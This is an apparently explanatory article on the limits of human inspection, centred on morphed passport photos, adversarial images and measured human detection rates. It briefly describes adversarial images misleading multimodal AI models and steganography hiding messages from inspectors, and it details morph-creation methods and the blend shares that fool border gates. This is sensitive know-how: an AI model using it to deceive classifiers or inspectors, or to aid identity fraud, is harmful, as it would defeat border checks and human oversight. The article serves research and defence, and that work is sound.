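# Inputs that humans and AI models read differently, and the limits of human inspection

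## What a reviewer sees and what a machine reads

Human inspection is a safeguard in which a person looks at something and approves or rejects it before anyone relies on it. A passport officer checks the photo on an application, a programmer reads a colleague's code change before it enters a product, and someone at an AI company looks through a sample of the text a model will learn from. Here, an artifact is anything a person reviews this way, such as a photo, a source file, a document, a dataset or a model's written answer.

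Regulators discuss a practice similar to inspection called human oversight, in which a person monitors an automated system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set four conditions for it to work: the person needs a means of intervening, the authority to use it, intentions that suit the role, and access to the information needed to judge. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, builds on these conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It warns that relying on people to catch errors assumes the errors will be obvious, whereas flawed systems often go wrong in subtle ways that even trained users miss.

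Inspection also depends on an assumption, seldom written down, that the reviewer and the machine interpret the artifact the same way. An officer approves a photo because it shows the applicant, but that approval is useful at the border only if the face-matching software there matches the photo to the applicant and nobody else. The software processes the numbers in a file, while the officer looks at a picture that another program has drawn from those numbers. The officer must judge that picture with human eyesight, in the minutes available, using whatever background knowledge he or she has. Meaning can be lost at any of these points, and it matters which, because a fix that works at one can be useless at another.

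### Four gaps

A display gap exists when the screen shows the reviewer something other than the data the machine reads. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that in February 2025 thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit by altering what its staff saw on screen, so that they authorised a different transaction from the one they believed they were approving.

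Bybit required at least three approvals. Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* explains that the attackers had compromised the web interface of Safe{Wallet}, the program that collected those approvals. Additional signers using the same interface therefore added no protection, and looking longer would not have helped any of them. The underlying data still contained the true transaction, and a second viewer outside the attackers' control could have shown it. The same remedy applies to source code in which special Unicode characters rearrange the text on screen, and to signed documents whose embedded macros change the visible wording after the signature.

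In a perception gap, the signal is on the screen, but people cannot reliably see it. A morph, for example, is a photo blended from two or more faces so that each person can pass as its subject. It may have slightly smoother skin than a normal photo and irregular texture in the hair. Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019), in *Face morphing attacks*, told volunteers to look for these signs, but the volunteers were no better at spotting morphs afterwards.

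Closer inspection of an edited photo can help only if traces of the editing remain in the pixels. Software or a comparison with a trusted photo may then reveal edits that the naked eye misses. Retouching the photo, or printing it and scanning the print, can remove some or all of these traces, and a reviewer who has only the photo may then be unable to detect the editing.

An attention gap is a more ordinary failure, in which the reviewer could see the content but does not open or read it. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had declared, staff were formally required to review debt notices. EDPS reports that many processed the notices without proper review, under policies and targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

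Looking harder works here because the reviewer can already see everything they need. But telling people to be careful does little when their targets reward speed. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) addresses working conditions instead, with a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during review, and rotation between tasks so that checking does not become a habit.

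The hidden-code gap is the hardest of the four to close by inspection, because the artifact has an ordinary meaning for everyone and a second meaning only for readers who share a key, a convention or a model. Suppose two people agree that a postcard mentioning the weather means "go ahead" and any other postcard means "wait". A censor could read every word of a card about rain in Lisbon and not learn that it means "go ahead".

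Nobody can recover the message from that postcard alone, because the agreement that gives it a second meaning is not on the card. A censor with hundreds of cards and a record of what the recipients did next might work it out. Steganography, the practice of hiding a message in an ordinary-looking artifact, deliberately exploits this difference between what an inspector and a recipient can read.

These gaps can occur together in real cases. For example, a line of code that displays misleadingly may also be in a file nobody opens. Hiring more reviewers might get the file opened, but they would all still see the misleading text.

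### Adversarial images

The best-known example of the perception gap is the adversarial image, a picture with tiny pixel changes that alter the label given by a classifier, a program that assigns images to categories. The attacker calculates how making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would shift a trained classifier's output, then adjusts the pixels to make a chosen wrong label more probable. Repeating this step produces a change δ to the image x that makes the wrong label likely. A cap ε keeps every pixel close to its original value, so that |δᵢ| ≤ ε for each pixel value i, with ε often between 2 and 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. A person still sees an elephant, but the classifier labels the image "clock". Large commercial models that take both images and text remain vulnerable. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) misled ten of them, including GPT-5.4 and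 Claude 4.6, in 77.1% of attempts on average.

Such changes can also influence people slightly. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, showed volunteers two versions of the same photo, one altered to push classifiers towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. There was no time limit. With changes of at most 2 intensity levels, people picked the version the attack favoured 52% of the time, against 50% for guessing. A neural network that had played no part in making the images picked it 85.3% of the time. The human bias grew with the size of the change, and it reversed when the question changed, so volunteers were not simply choosing the more distorted picture. But when they had to name what a single altered image showed, they made few errors even at 16 levels.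 The two-point bias in a forced comparison is good evidence about human vision, but it does not help a reviewer who approves images one at a time notice that one has been altered.

People do better when the task is to guess the machine's answer. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people reliably anticipated how machines would label a wide range of deceptive pictures, including collages and patterns like television static. Many of those pictures look odd, and critics cited by Veerabadran and colleagues argue that the agreement between people and machines is weak and depends on which images the experimenters chose.

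Training classifiers to resist small pixel changes does not necessarily make them categorise images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested four classifiers trained this way. They generated 1,008 images, each of which led two of the four classifiers to opposite answers, and asked 60 people to choose between the same two categories. On the images that targeted it, each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy.

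The scores had to average 50%, because on every image one classifier of the pair had to agree with the person and the other had to disagree. The experiment could still have found one classifier that agreed with people far more often than the others, but it did not. Seventeen other hardened classifiers, which were not used to make the images, give a fairer measure of the general mismatch. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. So hardening a classifier against small changes does not make a person's approval a good guide to how the classifier will treat more unusual images.

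*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) concerns the opposite mismatch, in which images are altered so heavily that people should no longer recognise them but the classifier still labels them correctly. Its test for human viewers includes a "Cannot tell" button so that a lucky guess among ten labels does not count as recognition.

A reviewer might also check only whether someone has tampered with an image, regardless of what it shows. How well this works depends heavily on the method of attack. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods that recolour or partly regenerate an image instead of capping the change to each pixel. In tests with 346 people, none of the methods produced images that passed as untouched. Capped changes are harder to spot. In a study in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), people who knew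 that some images were altered labelled 50 images, half of them altered. They flagged 42% of the altered images at a cap of 16 levels and 27.4% at a cap of 8.

### Counting a reviewer's errors

The miss rate is the share of bad artifacts that a reviewer passes as good. In the study just described, it was 58% at the larger cap and 72.6% at the smaller. It should be read alongside the false alarm rate, the share of good artifacts that the reviewer flags as bad, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero. At the smaller cap, people also judged the clean images less accurately, which suggests that they were worse at telling bad images from clean ones, not just more reluctant to flag them.

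Prevalence is the share of artifacts sent for review that are bad. Experimenters often set it at one half, but outside the laboratory it may be tiny. *FATE MORPH Part 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, describes the prevalence of morphs as "unknown".

The sensitivity measure d′ ("d-prime") combines the two error rates into one number for how well a reviewer separates bad from good:

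d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is one minus the miss rate. z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the curve's area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The formula assumes that good and bad artifacts each arouse varying degrees of suspicion, that the two sets of values form bell curves of equal width, and that the reviewer flags whatever exceeds some threshold. Under these assumptions, d′ is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. If the curves differ in width, d′ shifts somewhat with the threshold.

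In an invented example, a passport office receives 10,000 photos, 10 of which are morphs, a prevalence of 0.1%. Its reviewer has a miss rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 2%. The reviewer catches 7 morphs and flags about 200 of the 9,990 genuine photos, so only about 3 in 100 flagged photos are morphs. The reviewer's sensitivity is z(0.70) − z(0.02) = 0.524 + 2.054, or about 2.58.

Now the office asks the reviewer to flag anything doubtful, and the hit rate rises to 90% and the false alarm rate to 10%. The reviewer catches 9 morphs and wrongly flags 999 people. d′ is 2.56, practically the same as before, because the reviewer has only lowered the threshold for flagging a photo and is no better at telling morphs from genuine photos. Software has the same tradeoff. Ngan and Grother point out that raising a morph detector's threshold lowers the number of false alarms but increases the risk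 of missing real morphs.

A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell bad from good. Kramer and colleagues cite earlier experiments with crude morphs in which one group's average rose from 0.56 before advice to 2.69 after it, and another's from 0.96 to 2.32. For a reviewer with the same error rate on morphs and genuine photos, 0.56 means catching about 61% of morphs and wrongly flagging 39% of genuine photos, while 2.69 means catching about 91% and wrongly flagging 9%. Kramer and colleagues' own volunteers, who saw carefully retouched morphs, scored barely above zero.

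### Why a morph is an imperfect example

A person looking at an adversarial image of an elephant still sees the elephant, but a classifier misclassifies it. A face morph, however, fools both people and face matchers. A border guard sees that the passport photo resembles the traveller and probably lets the traveller through, and Ngan and Grother explain that a face recognition system will also compute a similarity high enough to do so. The harm is that the machine accepts two people for a passport that the official believes belongs to one.

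Morphs are therefore direct evidence about the perception gap and only indirect evidence about the others. An officer's failure to spot a blended face does not show how often programmers skip a file, or whether a censor could break a code. The case is useful because researchers have measured so much of it, in people as well as in software. NIST, for example, has published test results for morph detectors since 2019. The case also shows how much can depend on a single approval. Once the passport office accepts the photo, it prints a genuine passport, with all the watermarks and special inks that help officials catch forgeries.

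## How a morphed photo gets into a genuine passport, and how often it has happened

Passport fraud with a morph takes two people who look somewhat alike. The accomplice, who has a clean record, applies for the passport with the morphed photo. The traveller, whom border police would stop under his own name, then crosses the border as the accomplice. *The Magic Passport* (Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni, 2014) first described how this fraud could defeat automated border gates.

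Christoph Busch, who researches biometrics at universities in Norway and Germany, has said that the potential problem was known from 2009 and that the 2014 work proved it. His remarks appear in *International Conference on Biometrics for Borders* (2020), the record of a conference that Frontex, the EU's border agency, held in October 2019.

### From the passport office to the border gate

The pair blend their portraits, and the accomplice takes the result to the passport office. In many countries this is still a paper print of about 3.5 by 4.5 centimetres (Ferrara and Franco, 2022, *Morph Creation and Vulnerability of Face Recognition Systems to Morphing*). An officer compares the print with the person at the counter and then scans it. By then, many traces of the blending may be gone. According to Frontex, 97.3% of German passport offices worked from scanned photographers' prints in 2019.

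If the officer accepts the photo, the office issues a passport in the accomplice's name and stores the blend in its chip. Because the passport is genuine, it passes every optical and electronic check at the border. The accomplice gives it to the traveller, who goes to an automated gate. A camera photographs the traveller, and software compares that photo with the one in the chip. If the two are similar enough, the gate opens. The accomplice can use the same passport on another day.

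The morphed photo has to get past both the officer at the passport counter and the software at the border gate. The more it resembles the accomplice, the less likely the officer is to reject it, but it must contain enough of the traveller's face for the software to find a match. Ferrara told the Frontex conference that a blend with 20% to 30% of the traveller's face seemed to be the best compromise.

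### How forgers make the blend

The traditional method begins with landmarks, which are matching points on the two faces such as the corners of the eyes and the outline of the mouth. A program, or a patient person, marks them on both portraits. The forger then chooses a mixing factor α between 0 and 1, the traveller's share of the result. If landmark i is at position aᵢ in the accomplice's portrait and at tᵢ in the traveller's, the program places it in the morph at

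rᵢ = (1 − α)·aᵢ + α·tᵢ

The program joins the landmarks into a mesh of triangles and stretches each triangle of both portraits to fit the new positions. This step is called warping. Without it, laying one portrait over the other would produce a double exposure with misaligned eyes and mouths. Once the features line up, the program blends the colours at every point p:

M(p) = (1 − α)·A(p) + α·T(p)

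Here A and T are the warped portraits of the accomplice and the traveller. With α = 0.3, each pixel takes 30% of its colour from the traveller.

Automatic morphing tools place few landmarks on the hair, ears or forehead, so faint second outlines often appear there. Slightly misplaced landmarks can also leave double edges around the eyes or two reflections in one iris. A forger can hide the outlines by pasting in the hair and background from the accomplice's portrait. The eyes need careful retouching by hand. Ferrara and Franco describe this retouching as essential for fooling people and say it takes practice.

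Generative adversarial networks (GANs) can make morphs without this work. A GAN consists of two neural networks trained against each other, one generating faces and the other distinguishing them from real photos. To make a morph, software finds the list of numbers from which the generator would reproduce each portrait, averages the two lists and generates a face from the average. This method needs no landmarks, so it avoids the double outlines they cause. The first such system, MorGAN, produced images only 64 pixels wide, while passport standards require at least 90 pixels between the eyes. Later systems reached full passport quality but tended to lose the likeness. In results that Ferrara and Franco cite, one face matcher accepted 65% of StyleGAN morphs as a match for both people, compared with all of the landmark morphs. A successor that adjusted each image to preserve both identities reached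 93% to 94%.

Diffusion models, which create a picture by removing random noise step by step, have largely closed the remaining gap. *Arc2Morph* (Di Domenico, Franco and colleagues, 2026) uses a face recognition network to reduce each portrait to 512 numbers that describe the person's identity. It converts both sets of numbers into instructions for an image generator, takes a point between the two, and has the generator draw a face from that point. Separate programs control the pose and replace the background with plain white. The morphs fooled face matchers about as well as landmark morphs, long the most effective kind, and the code is public. Fooling face matchers doesn't mean the morphs would fool an officer, since generated faces can have telltale flaws of their own.

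### Why a face matcher accepts both people

A face matcher turns each photo into a list of numbers, calculates a similarity score for two lists, and reports a match if the score exceeds a threshold. Two photos of one person never give identical lists, because people age, change expression and stand in different light. The operator must therefore set the threshold low enough for ordinary travellers to get through, but high enough that strangers rarely match.

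An idealised example shows how a morph exploits that tolerance. Each list is an arrow of length one, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. Arrows for unrelated people are roughly at right angles and score about 0, while two photos of the same person might score 0.7. An arrow exactly halfway between two strangers is at 45 degrees to each of them, so it scores 0.71 with both. If the traveller's share is only 30%, the blend scores 0.92 with the accomplice and 0.39 with the traveller. A threshold of 0.35 would admit them both. Raising it to 0.5 would stop the traveller, but also any honest passport holder whose photo was so out of date that it scored 0.45. Real morphs do not fall so neatly between two faces, but the operator has to make the same trade-off.

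Researchers measure the danger with the mated morph presentation match rate (MMPMR), the share of morphs that match both contributors. Let s_A be a morph's similarity to a fresh photo of the accomplice, s_T its similarity to a fresh photo of the traveller, and τ the threshold. Then

MMPMR(τ) = share of morphs for which min(s_A, s_T) > τ

The formula takes the smaller score because the fraud fails if either person is rejected. When there are several fresh photos of each person, Busch (2023), in *Morphing Attack Detection*, counts a morph as successful if at least one photo of each person matches, which is like allowing repeated attempts at the gate. A stricter rule can give a much lower success rate. In his example with four matchers and five photos per person, 85% of morphs fool at least one matcher at least once, but only 28% fool all four matchers with all five photos.

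Ferrara and Franco tested three leading commercial matchers at the setting Frontex recommends for border gates, where about one in a thousand comparisons between different people produces a false match. On a large set of realistic morphs, the average MMPMR was 79.5% for equal blends and 31.9% for blends with a 30% share. Printing and scanning the images, which hides flaws from the officer, lowered these figures only to 72.9% and 31.6%. Biometric Update's *EAB examines biometric enrollment integrity protections against face morphing* reports a warning from Uwe Seidel of Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office that a 30% share can be enough for a match. The test supports his warning. Most morphs at that share failed, but a forger could try many blends on a matcher at home and submit only one that worked.

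A forger can also mix shape and colour in different proportions. In a second experiment, Ferrara and Franco made 560 morphs for each combination of proportions. Only 3.1% of the morphs matched both people when they moved the face shape halfway to the traveller's but kept the accomplice's colours and skin texture. The figure was 78.5% when they kept the accomplice's shape and mixed the colours equally. So a forger gains most by blending the colours and skin texture and leaving the shape nearly unchanged. This raised the success rate at the gate from 16–44%, for the usual blends with a 20% to 30% share, to 78–88%. Ferrara and Franco also say that an officer would be no more likely to notice, but they base this on looking at some of the images themselves, not on a test with officers.

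Better face recognition has not yet solved the problem. NIST plots MMPMR against the rate at which a matcher wrongly rejects people on ordinary photos, with every matcher set to mistake two strangers for the same person once in 10,000 comparisons, as its *FATE MORPH* explains. In October 2020, Biometric Update's *Face morphing threat to biometric identity credentials’ trustworthiness a growing problem* reported that in these comparisons, more accurate matchers were generally more likely to accept morphs, and the matchers that rejected the most morphs also rejected honest people most often. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*, Mei Ngan of NIST presented results for five leading developers in May 2026. Their matchers' errors on ordinary photos had fallen markedly over seven years, but their vulnerability to morphs had fallen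 little if at all.

Improving a face matcher can make it more likely to accept a morph, which Busch (2025), in *Challenges for Automated Face Recognition Systems*, calls the "morphing attack paradox". Developers improve matchers by training them to recognise someone despite bad light or ten years of ageing. A morph resembles a poor photo of each contributor, so this training also makes a match with the morph more likely. The match threshold offers little protection because operators set it using pairs of strangers, and a morph resembles each contributor more closely than a stranger would. Ngan has suggested that the weakness might disappear if developers trained matchers to tell identical twins apart, which matchers still do poorly.

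### The recorded cases

The case usually cited as the first was a different kind of fraud, in which an existing passport was altered. IDEMIA's *Facial Morphing* (2019) reports that in 2013 Germany's Federal Police caught someone with a British passport whose photo had been covered with a thin film. The film showed a blend of the owner's face and the face of the person presenting the passport. An officer could in principle have found the forgery by examining the page. An overlay also leaves the photo in the chip unchanged, so the method was better suited to a human check than to an automated gate.

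*Facial Morphing* adds that at least four European countries had since reported genuine passports issued with morphed photos, all discovered by chance. IDEMIA sells secure photo capture and face recognition, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. It considered these cases a tiny part of an enormous problem, but based that view on how easy morphing had become, not on a count.

The best-documented case of a morphed photo in a genuine passport was a protest. In September 2018, according to Busch (2022), German activists blended a photo of one of their members with one of Federica Mogherini, then the EU's foreign policy chief, and received an authentic German passport. Der Spiegel covered the protest, and Seidel discussed it and the interior ministry's response at the Frontex conference. The case is good evidence that a morph could get through a German passport application, but little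 evidence about whether a second person could travel on the passport, since Mogherini was not an accomplice hoping to use it.

According to Busch, Slovenian police reported in September 2021 that officers at Ljubljana airport had detected more than 40 morphing cases in the previous 12 months. The passports were part of an organised, paid service that took Albanian citizens to Canada through Vienna and Warsaw. Science Norway's *Manipulated photos enable two people to use the same passport* describes the photos as blends of an Albanian traveller and the passport's Slovenian owner. In his slides, Busch instead says that the Albanians themselves applied for Slovenian passports. Both accounts seem to come from the same police presentation, so they do not confirm each other. Still, a police count of cases at one airport over a stated period is better evidence than most of the record contains.

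Science Norway also quotes Busch on people in Mali who buy passports with morphed photos from European citizens of similar age and skin colour, but does not report how many cases there have been.

The Australian cases presented in April 2025 involve visas. Some visitors to Australia can apply for an electronic travel authority through a phone app that is supposed to take a live picture. Prince's *Operational Experiences with Biometric Attack Detection* shows suspicious pictures that the Department of Home Affairs received from emulators, programs that imitate a phone on a computer. In each picture, the middle of a traveller's face appeared to have been merged into the head of the same man in a yellow shirt. When a source photo included glasses, the merged picture always had thin metal frames with the lower rims missing.

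Prince, an official at the department, thinks the aim may have been to pass the app's quality checks while still matching the traveller's passport photo. If he is right, the traveller was using his own passport and nobody was sharing an identity. The department suspects that travel or immigration agents were involved in most cases where applicants broke the rule on live pictures. Prince also says that without "ground truth", meaning proof of how the pictures were made, the department cannot be certain they are morphs. The slides show that people send manipulated faces to a government system, but they do not add to the number of known morphed passports.

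### Counts that disagree

The most widely repeated total is that border inspectors around Europe have discovered over 1,000 passports with morphed photos. A Science Norway article gives this figure and cites research from 2022, but the figure is older. *Morph Passports and Border Control* (Busch, 2020) listed "1000+ reported cases" in January 2020, and Busch's slides from April 2023 repeated the number. Neither set of slides gives a source, a period or a list of countries. A running total should have risen between the two dates because of the Slovenian cases alone.

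Other figures come from polls at a NIST conference on face recognition and from a survey by iMARS, an EU-funded research project on morph detection. Biometric Update's *iMARS workshop reveals progress and incident growth in face image morphing* reported the survey in April 2024, while it was still open.

| Source of the count | Period | Morphs detected |
|---|---|---|
| Busch, origin of figure not given | Up to January 2020 | More than 1,000 |
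| NIST conference poll, in Biometric Update | Five years to October 2020 | 1 to 10 for 61% of respondents; 51 to 500 for 10%; more than 500 for 15% |
| Ljubljana airport police, in Busch | 12 months to September 2021 | More than 40 |
| iMARS survey of 20 agencies in 19 countries, in Biometric Update | Up to April 2024 | None for about half; 1 to 5 for the other half |
| NIST conference poll, in Biometric Update | 2024 | More than 200 for 10 of 112 respondents; at least 50 for another 6 |

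The iMARS answers add up to about 50 cases at most, a twentieth of Busch's total. The Ljubljana figure exceeds the survey's highest answer, so either that force did not take part or it counted differently. The latest poll suggests a higher total. If the 16 respondents who reported the most incidents all worked for different organisations, they saw at least 2,300 in a single year. But several of them may have worked for the same agency and reported the same cases. People who attend such a conference are also more likely than most to work where morphs turn up, and an "incident" could be a suspicious online application like the Australian ones.

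The low and high counts could both be roughly right if morphs are concentrated on a few routes. A smuggling ring that relies on one country's passports would produce dozens of cases at one airport and none at most others. In the polls, many respondents reported a handful of morphs and a few reported hundreds, which fits this explanation, but the polls are too imprecise to confirm it. When Busch was asked in October 2025 how frequent morphing attacks are, he answered that "no-one can answer this question", according to Biometric Update. He also gave no total in his May 2026 presentation, *EINSTEIN Project* (Busch, 2026).

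### Why prevalence remains unknown

The number of morphs that an agency detects depends on how many there are and on how many it misses:

detected morphs = photos checked × prevalence × (1 − miss rate)

None of the counts in the table comes with the number of photos checked or a miss rate for the people checking them. Forty detected cases could mean that 50 morphs arrived and officers missed 20% of them, or that 4,000 arrived and officers missed 99%. A successful fraud leaves little evidence, since the passport is genuine and the traveller has gone through. Ferrara and Franco give this as the reason nobody can readily estimate the true extent of the fraud.

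The forty morphs proven at Ljubljana set a minimum for the true number, and the travel route that came with them shows that somebody was selling the method. A rising count is harder to interpret, because an agency that trains its staff or buys a detector will find more morphs even if no more are arriving. A count of zero from an agency that cannot detect morphs is almost no evidence that none are arriving.

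People found most of the cases in the iMARS survey. This does not show that people are good at finding morphs, because many agencies may have had no detection software. Biometric Update reports that when 19 agencies were asked whether they would test the project's software, 15 said yes or maybe. The morphs that people notice are also likely to be the clumsier ones, so they are a poor guide to what a skilled forger submits. Some agencies in the survey had recorded over a hundred photos with other kinds of manipulation, which might mean that morphs are rarer than ordinary retouching, or only that they are harder to see.

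A sound estimate would require a random sample of issued passports, with each photo checked against a trusted picture of the holder. None of the counts above comes from such a sample. A Dutch search of driving licence photos came closer, because it covered a whole database rather than only suspicious cases. Gert Jan de Nijs of the Dutch Vehicle Authority told the Frontex conference that his agency had searched the photos of about 12 million people for faces that appeared in more than one record. About 1,800 people remained after the agency filtered out probable twins. The analysis was unfinished, and the cases explained by then were due to further twins, lookalikes and errors in earlier applications. Such a search can expose a morph only if both contributors are in the database, so it would miss a foreign traveller sharing a Dutch accomplice's licence.

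## Testing whether people can spot a morph

Experimenters can measure how often people miss morphs because they make the morphs themselves and know which photos are genuine. Counts of real cases don't give this rate. In some experiments people caught about four morphs in five, and in others they did little better than guessing. Much of the difference comes from how carefully the experimenters cleaned up the morphs and what they told people to look for.

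### Crude morphs and a few minutes of training

Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017), in *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, asked 28 volunteers to act as airport passport inspectors. Each volunteer saw 49 portraits, each beside a passport photo, and judged whether the two showed the same person. The researchers did not mention morphs. When the passport photo was an equal blend of the person in the portrait and a lookalike, the volunteers accepted it 68% of the time, compared with 8% when it showed only the lookalike.

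Another 42 volunteers first learned what morphing was and how to spot it, for example by looking for the "ghost outline of another face". They could answer "morph" as well as "match" or "mismatch". This group accepted 21% of the equal blends. The volunteers received both the briefing and the extra answer, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Individual volunteers identified between 14% and 100% of the equal blends as morphs.

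*Biometric face morph attack detection breakthroughs offer border security hope*, Biometric Update's report on a May 2026 talk by Robertson, is much gloomier. It reports that untrained people accepted just over two-thirds of equal blends, and that telling them about morphing improved this by only 10 percent. The first figure matches the 2017 experiment, but the published results of that experiment show acceptance falling from 68% to 21%, a drop of 47 percentage points.

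The mismatch may come from a mistake that also appears in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection* (Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues, 2022), which describes the same experiment as an error rate falling from 32% to 21%. But 32% was the share of morphs that the first group did not accept, so the difference of about 10 points compares the wrong numbers. That the talk contained this mistake is a guess, and Robertson may have been describing other data. The 2017 paper is the better source for its result.

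In *Detecting morphed passport photos*, Robertson, Mungall and colleagues (2018) tested training more thoroughly. Eighty people at a public workshop looked at sets of ten passport photos, each including five morphs, and picked out those that seemed digitally manipulated. They caught 48% of the morphs and wrongly flagged about a quarter of the genuine photos. They all then read advice to look for a ghostly second outline and for someone else's hair across the forehead. Half also practised on 20 pairs, each with one morph and one genuine photo, and saw the right answer after every choice.

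On a new set of photos, people who had only read the advice caught 71% of the morphs, and those who had also practised caught 79%. Both groups wrongly flagged 7% of the genuine photos. Most of the gain therefore came with the advice, which takes a minute to read. Practice helped only people who had done badly at the start.

### Retouched morphs

A forger can remove a second hairline with ordinary photo-editing software. Kramer and colleagues did this to their morphs, then repeated the 2018 experiment with advice rewritten for the subtler flaws that remained. In the practice round, volunteers picked the morph out of each pair 51.3% of the time, compared with 89% in 2018 and the 50% expected from guessing. They got 54% right on the first five pairs and 47% on the last five, so they showed no sign of learning from the answers.

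Another 40 volunteers judged photos one at a time, which is closer to a passport officer's job. The 20 who had read the advice caught 59% of the morphs and wrongly flagged 45% of the genuine photos, compared with 50% and 43% for the 20 who had not. The difference was not statistically significant, but with groups this small, the experiment may not have detected a modest benefit. Even if the advice does help, a passport office with these error rates would question nearly half of its honest applicants.

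In *Perceptual and computational detection of face morphing*, Nightingale, Agarwal and Farid (2021) also used high-quality morphs, made from a more diverse set of faces. People struggled to tell whether two photos showed the same person and whether a photo was a morph. Godage and colleagues give the success rate at spotting morphs as 58.3% without training and 59.2% with it.

### Comparing a morph with a living person

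Officers often have the applicant in front of them, so Kramer and colleagues tested their morphs in person. Students approached 1,410 strangers outdoors on a university campus, showed each one a single passport-sized print and asked, "Is the image a photo of me?" The strangers said yes to 83% of the students' own photos, 16% of photos of a lookalike and 49% of equal blends of the two.

An equal blend rarely looked equally like both people. In 19 pairs, both students presented the same morph, and in only one pair did strangers accept it equally often from each student. The student the morph looked more like was accepted 62% of the time on average. This imbalance helps a forger, because if the traveller later uses an automated gate, only the accomplice has to convince a person at the passport counter.

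The students next asked whether there was any reason not to accept the print as an ID photo. Of the 470 people looking at a morph, only 15 mentioned anything like digital editing, and another 14 said the face or hair looked odd. The strangers then read the advice and answered a direct question about whether the photo was a morph. They identified 64% of the morphs but also called 36% of the students' genuine photos morphs.

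The rate of 15 people in 470, about 3%, is the best indication in these experiments of how often people notice a good morph unprompted. But passers-by with nothing at stake are a poor stand-in for passport officers, so the figure is weak evidence of the rate at a real counter.

### Professionals

Godage and colleagues tested people who check identities for a living, mostly government employees, from more than 40 countries, on two tasks. In single-image detection (S-MAD), the reviewer sees only the suspect photo. In differential detection (D-MAD), the reviewer compares it with a trusted photo of the person presenting it, such as one from a border gate. The 410 professionals who did the single-image task averaged 59.0% correct, and the 469 who did the differential task averaged 64.1%.

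| Job | Correct with a trusted photo (people tested) | Correct with the suspect photo alone (people tested) |
|---|---|---|
| Face comparison experts | 72.6% (44) | 64.6% (39) |
| Document examiners, second line | 68.6% (40) | 62.6% (34) |
| Document examiners, third line | 65.7% (30) | 61.5% (25) |
| Border guards | 64.7% (30) | 55.2% (26) |
| Passport, visa and ID case handlers | 63.5% (150) | 56.7% (137) |
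| ID experts | 63.1% (53) | 57.2% (50) |
| Document examiners, first line | 60.8% (38) | 57.6% (30) |
| Students, for comparison | 56.9% (103) | Not tested |

First-line examiners do routine checks and pass difficult cases to the second and third lines. Godage and colleagues report exactly the same two scores for 84 people in other jobs as for border guards. This is probably a copying error, since the repeated scores do not fit the overall averages.

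Face comparison experts did best on both tasks, and with a trusted photo their lead over the other professions was statistically significant. But individual experts ranged from 24% to 99.5% correct. Length of training was a poor guide to skill, so managers cannot use it as a substitute for testing people. People with six to twelve months of training in facial examination scored 67.6% with a trusted photo and 62.5% without one, while those with more than five years scored 62.5% and 56.9%. These figures do not show that experience makes anyone worse, because people with long service may also differ in other ways, such as being older or having moved into management.

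All these percentages need careful reading because most of the test items contained a morph. According to the paper's breakdown, 384 of the 400 pairs in the differential task did. The individual scores appear to be simple percentages of correct answers. If so, someone who answered "morph" every time would have scored 96%. In the single-image task, two-thirds of the photos were morphs, so the same strategy would have scored 67%, well above the professionals' average.

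The separate error rates are more informative. With a trusted photo, people missed between 35% and 39% of the morphs and wrongly flagged about 37% of the genuine digital photos. With single digital photos, they missed 38% and wrongly flagged 45%. When the single photos had been printed and scanned, people missed fewer morphs (32%) but wrongly flagged 60% of the genuine photos. Printing and scanning seem to have made people more likely to call any photo a morph.

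The same imbalance weakens the paper's most encouraging result. In the differential task, accuracy rose from 57.5% on the first hundred pairs to 69.5% on the last hundred, which Godage and colleagues take as a sign that training would work. But participants saw their score after each hundred pairs and could have improved it just by answering "morph" more often. They also kept seeing the same 48 people. Accuracy did not clearly rise in the single-image task.

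Godage and colleagues conclude that software outperforms people, but only one of their four programs did so decisively. When given a trusted photo for comparison, that program missed no morphs and wrongly flagged 4% to 6% of genuine photos. A second program labelled every photo a morph, so it scored below the human average. The two single-image programs scored 57% to 73% and people scored 54% to 58%, where the score is the average of accuracy on morphs and accuracy on genuine photos. One of the single-image programs wrongly flagged more than three-quarters of the genuine photos.

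### What training teaches

The sensitivity measure d′ makes the experiments easier to compare. The d′ values below for Godage and colleagues are approximations based on group averages.

| Experiment | Morphs caught | Genuine photos wrongly flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robertson and colleagues (2018), crude morphs, before advice | 48% | About 25% | 0.45 to 0.70 |
| The same, after advice | 71% | 7% | 2.29 |
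| The same, after advice and practice | 79% | 7% | 2.62 |
| Kramer and colleagues, retouched morphs, no advice | 50% | 43% | 0.22 |
| The same, after advice | 59% | 45% | 0.38 |
| Kramer and colleagues, live person present, after advice | 64% | 36% | 0.73 |
| Godage and colleagues, single digital photo | 62% | 45% | 0.4 |
| Godage and colleagues, digital photo with a trusted photo | 61% to 65% | 37% | 0.6 to 0.7 |

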